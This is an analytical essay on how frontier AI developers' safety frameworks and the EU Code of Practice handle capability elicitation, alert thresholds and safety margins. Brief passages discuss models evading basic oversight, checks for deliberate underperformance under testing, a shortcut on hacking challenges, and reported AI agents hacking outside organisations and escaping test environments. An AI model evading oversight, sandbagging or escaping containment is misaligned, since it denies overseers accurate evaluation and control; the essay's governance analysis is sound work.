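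### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the two main changes were the TCLs and a higher standard of security against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups.

One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack that does significant harm. The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Version 3.0 had treated this ability as an exploratory level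 with no explicit rules for accepting the risk. Google now has to periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk once a model reaches this TCL.

A TCL can work as a second safety margin. If weak tests make a model that has reached the CBRN CCL appear to have reached only the TCL, Google will still have applied some safeguards and reviewed them before release. It would not have written a safety case, which it requires only at a CCL. Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so it has no comparable warning that a model is about to reach a TCL. It also has no TCL for cybersecurity, where Gemini models have set off the most alerts.

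### The cybersecurity alerts

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach the alert threshold in cybersecurity. Google investigated and concluded that neither had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). The next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, also reached the alert threshold, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

The test had 50 hacking challenges, and Google focused on the 12 hardest, which were at the level of an experienced professional. Each covered a single difficult step, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. The scaffold prompted the model to make and revise plans, and let it run commands and Python scripts and search the web. Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved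 11. It used an unintended shortcut in two of those, but experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have succeeded without the shortcut, and counted both as solved.

Google then looked at early results from 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack. The model might have to scout a network, exploit a flaw, map what lies behind it and exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL and released it, keeping its cybersecurity safeguards in place as a precaution.

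There are good arguments for this decision. Google had commissioned the harder challenges because it expected the old ones to become too easy, not to cancel an inconvenient alert. METR had warned in 2024 that developers would be tempted to invent tests for that purpose. Complete attacks are also closer to the harm the CCL describes than isolated steps are. Outside testers found that the model did some tasks faster than people but still struggled with hard ones.

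The model's failure to solve any of the 13 challenges is much weaker evidence of how far it was from the CCL. The 95% upper limit on the share of similar challenges it could solve is about 21%. An all-or-nothing score can also stay near zero while the underlying skills improve. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model succeeds at each 30% of the time. It completes the attack in about 0.8% of attempts, so it has about an 8% chance of solving the challenge in ten tries. If its success rate at each stage doubles to 60%, that chance rises to about 75%.

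The number of tries matters almost as much. The model with a 30% success rate at each stage would have about an 80% chance of solving the challenge in 200 tries. The token budget matters too, as AISI's simulated network attack showed. Reporting how many stages Gemini 3 Pro completed would therefore have revealed more about the remaining margin than reporting how many attacks it finished.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google again found that the model had not reached the CCL and kept its safeguards active. By then the alert had lost most of its value as a warning, because every new flagship model was likely to trigger it. A useful warning now has to come from the harder challenges, but Google gave no alert threshold for those when it reported the zero result.

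### A biology alert that later disappeared

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card dates from August 2025, was the first model to trigger the CBRN alert. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning DNA and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. The alert result differed at least partly because the framework had changed. Google had published version 3.0 between the two models, and it said that its methods, which had previously concentrated on a model's abilities, now measured more directly the additional harm a model might cause in the real world.

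Additional harm is a better measure than quiz scores, which may reflect knowledge that a novice couldn't use in a laboratory. Google's experts tried to get useful help from Gemini 3 Pro for detailed attack scenarios and compared that help with what they could find on the web. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mostly saved time. Outside testers of its chemical and biological abilities found that it sometimes made users with less technical training do worse.

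Harm is harder to measure soon after a model is finished. Google drew on early results from a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. Google also ran its full CBRN tests on a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, followed by limited tests on the final one. It found no material difference in general ability between the two versions, but only the limited tests could have detected any late gains specific to biology.

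Google kept its CBRN safeguards even though the alert no longer applied. This made the change of method less risky. It also means the alert threshold had little influence on the decision to keep the safeguards.

### Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on elicitation, including one for cybersecurity. In the CBRN assessment, Google considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Google is right to cover these subjects because it relies on test scores to trigger its alerts.

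Google found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research from Argon. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. The corresponding CCL requires AI progress to be substantially faster than it was historically, so this finding would put Argon below that level.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, 15 days after publishing the Argon safety post. The company presents Carbon as its strongest model and stresses its cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses on 10 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

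Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A new model needs a full assessment before its first general release, but a new version needs one only if it meets both of the conditions in version 3.1 of the framework. A version with large post-training improvements could therefore get a lighter check if Google judged that its earlier reasoning still held.

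### Google's case for alerts, and what they can miss

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it said it would test models often enough to have notice before one reached a CCL, leaving time to prepare security and safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added that it wanted to address risks in proportion to their severity, and that it applies some protections before a model reaches a CCL.

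Because an alert triggers only an investigation, Google can set its alert thresholds low and catch more of the dangerous models. It would have good reason to set them high if every alert automatically led to the strongest safeguards. The investigation can use slower methods, such as expert review and laboratory trials, that would be impractical for every version of a model.

The advantage depends on the first score being roughly right. Suppose that on the invented test, with the CCL at 80 and the alert threshold at 65, a model could score 75 but scores only 60 because of a weak scaffold, so it sets off no alert. Three months later, its successor could score 90, well past the CCL, but scores 75 with the same scaffold and sets off the first alert. To get an alert before a model passed the CCL, Google would have had to set the threshold at 50, allowing 15 points for progress between tests and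 15 for weak elicitation.

Outsiders can open up a gap of that size within days, as Poetiq did with Gemini 3 Pro on abstract puzzles.

In both recent versions of the framework, Google notes that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, so its tests must be conservative. It makes a reasonable exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself, and so it also uses evidence of its own progress. For the other risks, Google does not say how much allowance it makes for outsiders' extra effort.

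A follow-up investigation may not correct weak elicitation either. Google describes the same scaffold for both sets of hacking challenges, so a fault in it could have lowered both the score that triggered the alert and the score that led Google to dismiss the danger. Retesting the model with a different scaffold, a larger budget or another team would be a better check than harder challenges alone.

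Under version 3.1, Google may change the alert threshold if it finds that an alerted model is still distant from the CCL and that its risks are acceptable. Raising a threshold that was too low is sensible, since constant false alarms are useless. But if the model looked distant because elicitation was weak, the higher threshold would also delay the warning about the next model.

The best protection against this is a rule that Google explained in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. When Google decides whether a model may have reached a critical capability level (CCL), it includes a safety margin for uncertainty, such as that caused by the limits of its tests. If it cannot rule out that the model has reached the CCL, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly. This resembles the rule about doubt that Anthropic dropped in 2026, and Google's first response to the Deep Think alert shows that it can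 reach such a finding. However, Google does not say how large the margin is, and version 3.1 of the framework, published five months after the report, does not include the rule for CCLs.

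## What Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and other developers promise

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and testing schedules, and quoted the relevant passages. Seven companies stated that they intended to draw out a model's full capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology group. The five that did not were xAI, NVIDIA, the coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Canadian developer Cohere. METR's summary table shows whether each element is present, but not how detailed it is.

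Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced their frameworks. The table covers Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The entries for NVIDIA come from METR's comparison.

| | Elicitation | Safety margin | Later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
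| Meta | "Maximum elicitation", with extra training before an open release | None stated | Slightly modified models keep the original's risk rating |
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning or scaffolding, extrapolated to an attacker's resources | "Safety buffer" in a heading, with no definition | Check at least every six months |
| Amazon | "Maximal capability evaluations", with no elicitation methods named | None stated | Retest before major updates |
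| xAI | No commitment | "Appropriate safety margins" of no stated size | Full assessment at least once a year |
| NVIDIA | No commitment | No capability thresholds | No testing schedule |

### Meta's testing instructions

Meta gives the most detailed instructions of the five. Its testers may fine-tune a model on relevant tasks or remove its refusals. When they test it as an agent, they give it scaffolding built for the task and a generous token budget. They then read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix, as METR had recommended in 2024. These written instructions are a clear improvement, since the Future of Life Institute had found no disclosed elicitation methods for Meta five months earlier. Meta published the framework along with a safety report on its Muse Spark model, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

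Meta lets the token budget extend until performance levels off or the budget reaches the model's maximum context length, the most text the model can handle at once. Scaffolding can let a model continue a task well past that length, so a tester who stopped there could miss abilities that appear only with a large budget, as in AISI's simulated network attack.

Meta states no safety margin, but its hacking tests leave some room for under-elicitation because they start with easy tasks. The first tasks are simple puzzles with one target and few defences. If a model's chance of solving them within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that its risk is "moderate or lower" and runs no harder tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and holds back deployment until it has tested the model on realistic attacks, such as breaking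 into a defended network of several machines.

If the puzzles in a category are equally hard and the attempts are independent, solving 75% within ten attempts corresponds to a success rate of only about 13% per attempt. A model can therefore trigger the harder tests while failing most of its attempts. Weak scaffolding could still hide a model's capability. With a success rate of 8% per attempt, a model has about a 57% chance of solving a puzzle within ten attempts, so Meta wouldn't run the harder tests. Better scaffolding that doubled the rate to 16% would raise that chance to about 83%, which is above the threshold. In this case, Meta relies on the difference in difficulty between a puzzle and a real attack, but it doesn't say how large it thinks that difference is.

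Meta presumes that a model with minor fine-tuning, scaffolding or new tools has the same risk rating as the original, and applies at least equivalent safeguards. This saves it from testing every small variation, but it is risky when a model is just below the high threshold and a small gain would be enough to cross it. Meta writes a new report when its own changes materially increase dangerous abilities, and updates an existing one when circumstances materially alter its assessment. It doesn't forecast what outsiders will add to a particular model, though it reviews every year whether the framework itself will be adequate for the next 12 months.

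### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft tells its testers to fine-tune the model, or to improve its prompts and scaffolding, for example by having several agents work together. It also says the resources used for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". Suppose testers spend $10,000 on computing time for a hacking test, but the threat model includes a group with $1 million. The group's budget is 100 times larger, or about 6.6 doublings, so if each doubling adds 3 points, the testers should add about 20 points to the measured score. Microsoft doesn't prescribe a method for the extrapolation, but the principle is sound, and outsiders could examine the extrapolated score if Microsoft published it.

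Microsoft uses the phrase "safety buffer" in a heading, but the text beneath it does not describe one. After adding safeguards, Microsoft retests the model to confirm that its risk is low or medium, and pauses development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Medium is the level directly below high, so a model can meet this condition while only just short of high risk.

Microsoft's six-monthly check is more useful. Its stated purpose is to measure progress in "post-training capability enhancements, including fine-tuning and tooling", and it applies even if Microsoft has not changed the model. However, the check uses general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, science and software engineering. Only models that show frontier capabilities on these benchmarks are then tested for dangerous capabilities, and better scaffolding for hacking might not change the general scores.

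Microsoft also runs this check when it fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. None of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used that much compute. Models already covered by the framework still get the six-monthly check.

Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of a model's dangerous abilities. That is the right aim, but Amazon doesn't mention scaffolding, token budgets or fine-tuning for the tests. It lists benchmarks, expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Amazon retests a released model before making a major update, so an outsider's improvement would not prompt a new test. It has one threshold for each risk and no lower warning level.

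### The scores xAI set and dropped

xAI initially proposed fixed benchmark scores as thresholds. In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) gave examples of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills, and 65% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the virology test, and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. The example threshold was therefore cautious, since leading models had already passed it.

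xAI removed these capability thresholds from the final version in August 2025, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out. They add that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two numerical conditions for deployment, both about behaviour. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls MASK almost irrelevant to catastrophic misalignment.

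The danger with a limit on answered questions is that testers make too little effort to get around the safeguards. A user with an independent 5% chance of getting an answer each time they rephrase a question has about a 64% chance of getting one within 20 tries. The limit also doesn't measure what the model could do without its refusals, which is what matters if someone steals the weights.

The June 2026 version omits both numbers. xAI now promises a "margin of security" and "appropriate safety margins", terms from the EU Code, but doesn't publish the size of these margins or the risk tiers they apply to. It promises state-of-the-art tests without saying how hard its testers will try to draw out a model's abilities. It lists forecasts of general trends among the evidence it collects, but does not commit to forecasting gains from better elicitation. Between yearly assessments, it may run smaller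 tests after an incident or a model update, or if it has reason to think its earlier judgement no longer holds.

Companies have a legal reason to avoid putting numbers on their safety margins. As Stelling and colleagues note, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It is easier to show that a company broke a 5% limit than that its margin was not "appropriate".

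NVIDIA commits to even less. METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework, so there is no threshold below which to set a safety margin. According to Stelling and colleagues, NVIDIA scores each risk by its likelihood, severity and observability. Weak elicitation could lower the likelihood score without anyone noticing, and NVIDIA has no testing schedule that would correct the score later.

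### Fixed scores and real-world outcomes

Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. It starts from a catastrophe, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and describes how an attacker might bring it about. A model reaches the high threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios. Meta defines this phrase as being a material factor in the outcome. Most developers have similar thresholds for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says the published thresholds typically depend, with slight variations, on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise compared with other available resources.

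Under-elicitation can make a model look safe with either approach, but the mistake is easier to find with a fixed score. Suppose the threshold is 60 on a public benchmark and a developer's model scores 50. If an outsider gets 65 with a better prompt, everyone can see that the model has crossed the threshold. Anyone can also calculate the margin. But a benchmark score may have little to do with danger, and the developer may have to replace the benchmark when models approach full marks.

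An outcome threshold is closer to the harm, but weak elicitation can distort the result in more ways. The scaffolding may be poor, and the people in an uplift study may not know how to use the model well. Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with only the internet and 30% complete it with the model. If a week of practice with the model would have raised the second figure to 45%, the study has measured an uplift of 10 percentage points instead of 25. An outsider who discovered this could not show that the model had crossed a threshold, because nobody has said how many points make a contribution "substantial".

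The baseline for measuring uplift can also shift. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models, and Meta's definition of an uplift study allows the comparison group to use existing AI models. As existing models improve, the measured uplift of a new model shrinks, even if a novice using it can do just as much damage.

A developer can combine the two approaches by defining the threshold as an outcome and publishing a cautious test score that triggers further work. Meta does this for hacking, but its example numbers for biology concern refusals. On a benchmark called BioTIER, a model that needs safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against each of a typical set of attacks. The model could therefore give an attacker unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions and still pass, which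 is generous for a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards.

### How outside reviewers scored the promises

Stelling and colleagues went further than METR by grading the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One or more researchers scored each framework, and others checked the scores for consistency.

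Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Meta scored 21%, Microsoft and Amazon 18%, and xAI and NVIDIA 16%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

Three of the criteria bear on under-elicitation:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Low scores |
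|---|---|---|
| Elicitation methods | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| How often the developer tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Allowance for post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |

The best score for post-training enhancements was 50%, so even the leaders made weak allowance for later gains. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, but they report no separate score for margins in their results on thresholds and testing.

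A company can score well by making a clear promise, even if it doesn't keep the promise or design the tests well. OpenAI, for example, got its 90% for describing how it elicits capabilities. Some of the scores are also out of date. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since dropped that version's elicitation standard and testing intervals. It also graded Meta's first framework, which lacked many of the instructions in the current one.

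The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but finds that these still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

### When anyone can download the model

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it has to consider later modifications before the release. Before Meta releases a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, the company plans to train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most that attackers could achieve. This resembles OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and is the strongest commitment on elicitation in these five frameworks.

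Meta's rule that modified models must keep their safeguards cannot stop someone who has the weights from removing those safeguards. In practice, a model is safe to publish only if it stays below the high threshold without safeguards, or if its safeguards survive further training by an attacker.

The margin also has to last longer when a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose the length of task a given model can complete doubles every year as new techniques appear. A developer that retests a hosted model after six months needs a factor of about 1.4, while one that publishes the weights needs a factor of eight to cover three years. This probably overstates the problem, since most attackers would switch to a stronger open model when one appeared, but a developer that relies on this is depending on others to release something more dangerous.

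Several Chinese developers that publish model weights have made no comparable promises. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the field, DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit nor published a framework. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the commitments but had not published a framework.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI have published a framework that uses "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warnings, which work much like Google's alert thresholds. The laboratory applied the framework to seven areas of risk, including hacking, biology and self-replication, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated that report in February.

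## The EU Code's safety margin and forecasts

A developer can weaken its own framework at any time, as xAI did when it dropped its benchmark scores. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models also have a legal duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with such models. Article 55 doesn't mention safety margins, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has a rule on them.

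### The Code's legal standing

The rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. Those companies can follow the Code or show another way that they meet their obligations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the preamble of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

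The Code's signatories include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies had signed by the summer of 2026. Meta declined to sign, but Article 55 still applies to it, so it has to satisfy the regulator by other means.

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum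 is €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its powers only if these are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

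A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The dispute matters for safety margins because signatories must apply the margin to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it.

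### What Measure 4.1 requires

The Code consists of broad commitments and numbered measures that put them into practice. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must set systemic risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, though they may add other factors such as its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people.

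Because the Code requires a tier that has not been reached, a developer whose model reaches the highest tier must add another. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, and on 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra met the higher one, Critical. To follow the Code, OpenAI needs a tier above Critical, because otherwise it has no unreached level to keep a safety margin from. It also needs tiers for manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not cover.

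A signatory then decides whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It must apply its criteria "incorporating a safety margin". This margin covers more than the distance between a test score and a capability threshold. A model that has reached a high tier may still pose an acceptable risk if its safeguards are good enough, so the margin must also allow for safeguards that work less well than expected.

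The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The measure contains no number, unit or method of calculation, but the chapter's introductory recitals give some guidance on what "appropriate" means. Signatories recognise there that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, and that a simpler method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available scientific data.

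Signatories must account for three kinds of uncertainty. One is change in the source of the risk, and the Code's example is an improvement in capabilities after the assessment. This is the later gain *G* in the inequality *M* + *G* + *U* < *T*. The wording covers any such improvement, whether the developer trains the model further or an outsider builds a better scaffold. Measure 4.1 does not exclude unlikely improvements, whereas version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded "surprising advances" and Google assesses the systems that people will "likely" build. The measure also sets no time limit, so each signatory must decide whether to allow for six months of progress or three years.

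Another kind of uncertainty, which belongs in *U*, comes from the assessment itself. The Code's examples are under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer could estimate historical accuracy from its own records. Suppose it has tested ten earlier models, and outsiders later beat its scores by 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 13 and 30 points. A margin of 13 points would have been enough for nine of the ten. The record probably understates under-elicitation, since criminals don't publish their best results, but it is much better evidence than a general impression that the testers are thorough.

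The last kind concerns safeguards, which people may bypass or switch off and a model may subvert. A small error in estimating how well they work can matter a great deal. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in tests but only 95 once attackers have studied it, five times as many get through. For models that developers already treat as dangerous, as they did Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent at release, this part of the margin matters more than the part that covers slightly low capability test results.

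Signatories must "take into account" these uncertainties, which is weaker than a duty to keep a margin wide enough to cover them. The Code also doesn't specify how to combine them. If the developer of the invented model that scores 40 against a threshold of 60 adds 12 points for later techniques and 10 for uncertainty, the total is 62 and the model fails. The developer might instead treat the two figures as independent random errors and take the square root of the sum of their squares. That adds about 16 points, for a total of 56, and the model passes. Measure 4.1 doesn't forbid this method, although it would be a mistake, because later techniques are expected to raise the score, while a random error is equally likely to raise or lower it.

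### How the wording changed

The European Commission's third draft, from March 2025, had a whole measure on safety margins that was more specific than the final text, which came four months later.

| | Third draft (March 2025) | Final chapter (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Width | "Sufficiently wide" | "Appropriate" |
| Form | A number where possible | Not specified |
| Under-elicitation | The margin must be "representative" of it | An example of an uncertainty to take into account |
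| Later improvements | After the model's release | After the assessment |
| Safeguards | Separate margin | Part of the same margin |
| Timeline forecasts | Every capability-based tier not yet reached | The next tier only |

The most important loss from the draft is its preference for numerical margins. Under the draft, signatories would have had to make best efforts to express margins in relative, percentage or proportional terms. A developer that used a test scored from 0 to 100 but described its margin only in words would have had to explain why a number was impossible. Under the final text, it can describe the margin in words without explanation.

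The final text improves on the draft in two ways. First, it drops the option for a developer that could not give a number to use other approaches, including spending more on elicitation. More elicitation makes the measured score more accurate, but it can't reveal what people will do with techniques that don't exist yet, so it is a poor substitute for a margin. Second, the final text counts time from the assessment instead of the release, which covers gains that a developer makes in between. Such gains are a practical concern, since Google ran its full weapons tests on a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro than the one it released.

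In notes to the third draft, the drafters called safety margins crucial but "still a developing practice", so they had made clear that a margin could be qualitative. An earlier draft had also required companies to define their risk tiers on a fixed scale that was comparable between signatories. The drafters removed that requirement because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. As a result, even if OpenAI and Google both kept a 15% margin, the two margins might not be comparable.

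### The duties that look ahead

Several other measures require signatories to consider what a model or its successor will be able to do later. They differ in whether they would account for capability gains that come from better elicitation alone, without any change to the model.

| Measure | Duty | Would it catch a gain from elicitation alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached | Only if the estimate includes gains on existing models |
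| 3.1 | Gather general information, for example by forecasting trends | Possibly, through a literature search |
| 4.2 | Act if the risk will foreseeably soon be unacceptable | Yes, if the gain is foreseeable |
| 7.2 | Disclose the margin and what would invalidate the safety argument | Yes, if the company lists such a gain |
| 7.3, point 4 | Describe development plans for the next six months | Only the company's own plans |
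| 7.6 | Update the report when the argument weakens | Yes, once the company knows of the gain |

Under Measure 1.1, signatories must include timeline estimates in their frameworks. An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on joint forecasts with competitors. They must also state their assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose a company's best model scores 60 on a test, the next tier begins at 80, and the scores of new models rise by 5 points a month. The company would expect to reach that tier in four months. If better scaffolding adds 10 points to the scores of existing and new models alike, it would get there in two. A company that considered only new training runs in its forecast would therefore have half as long as it expected to prepare its safeguards.

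Measure 3.1 of the Code lists trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use, which mostly determine how good the next model will be. It doesn't list scaffolding or prompting, and companies can choose other methods of gathering information instead. The third draft had a separate measure on forecasting, which suggested experiments to see how performance grows with inference compute. Through experiments of this kind, AISI learned how much hacking ability had gone undetected with a small token budget. The final Code's measures on risk analysis don't include these experiments.

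Measure 4.2 requires signatories to act on the forecasts. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the signatory must ensure that the risk is and will remain acceptable before it proceeds. It must add safeguards and reassess the risk, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

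This is a stronger duty than most developers have set themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, which it later confirmed. Under Measure 4.2, it would have had to act as soon as it could reasonably foresee that the risk would become unacceptable, which may have been weeks earlier. However, the Code doesn't define "soon", and a company that never forecasts gains from elicitation can say that it did not foresee them.

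### Disclosure and updates

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out the risks and the company's reasons for accepting them. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include "details of the safety margins incorporated". The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

These conditions could make up for much of the vagueness in Measure 4.1. For example, a company could write that its argument fails if anyone gets the model to score above 52 on a test where its own staff got it to score 40. The company would then have stated a 12-point margin that anyone with access to the report can check. If it wrote only that its argument depends on "no significant change in capabilities", the AI Office would learn very little.

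Point 4 of Measure 7.3 also requires the report to describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The company must explain how the abilities of future versions may differ and which new safeguards it plans. This tells the AI Office about further post-training, which can greatly improve a model's performance, but not about what customers or attackers might do with the model.

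Measure 7.6 deals with them more directly. A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Examples include access to new tools, more inference compute, changes in how people build the model into other systems, and any development that suggests the assessment was materially inaccurate. Evidence like XBOW's hacking results with GPT-5, a week after the model's release, could meet this test.

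The company can respond to the gain only if it knows about it, and Measure 3.5 makes it more likely to find out. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. An evaluator with a helpful-only model and a good scaffold can measure part of the elicitation gap, which few outsiders could do without this access.

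Even without new evidence, a company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. The Code's examples of changed capabilities include extra tools and inference compute, neither of which alters the model's weights, so an outsider's scaffold should count as well. A developer might still argue that a scaffold changes what people can do with a model but not the model itself. Unless the AI Office insists that scaffolds count, a company could leave an unchanged model untested for a year while better scaffolds spread.

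The third draft dropped an earlier plan for re-evaluation every six months, partly to avoid unnecessary work. The six-month rule in the final chapter is useful because gains from elicitation tend to come from many small improvements, none of which would trigger an update by itself. If five new techniques each add 4 points, a company might see no material change at any stage, yet its original estimate would end up 20 points too low.

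### What signatories have put in writing

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that a hypothetical developer might adopt to follow the Code, and it shows how little a framework needs to contain on margins. Its passage on margins closely follows Measure 4.1 and would commit the developer to a margin for each risk that accounts for later improvements, under-elicitation and weak safeguards. It suggests that the developer might base the allowance for under-elicitation on historical precedent, but gives no number or formula.

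The template's tiers are more concrete. A model reaches the hacking tier if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer could truthfully use the template's wording with a safety margin of 8 or of 1.5. METR's own measurement noise and a doubling from later techniques would suggest the larger margin, under which the developer would treat a model as having reached the tier at a measured time horizon of one hour. With a margin of 1.5, it would wait until the model reached five hours and 20 minutes.

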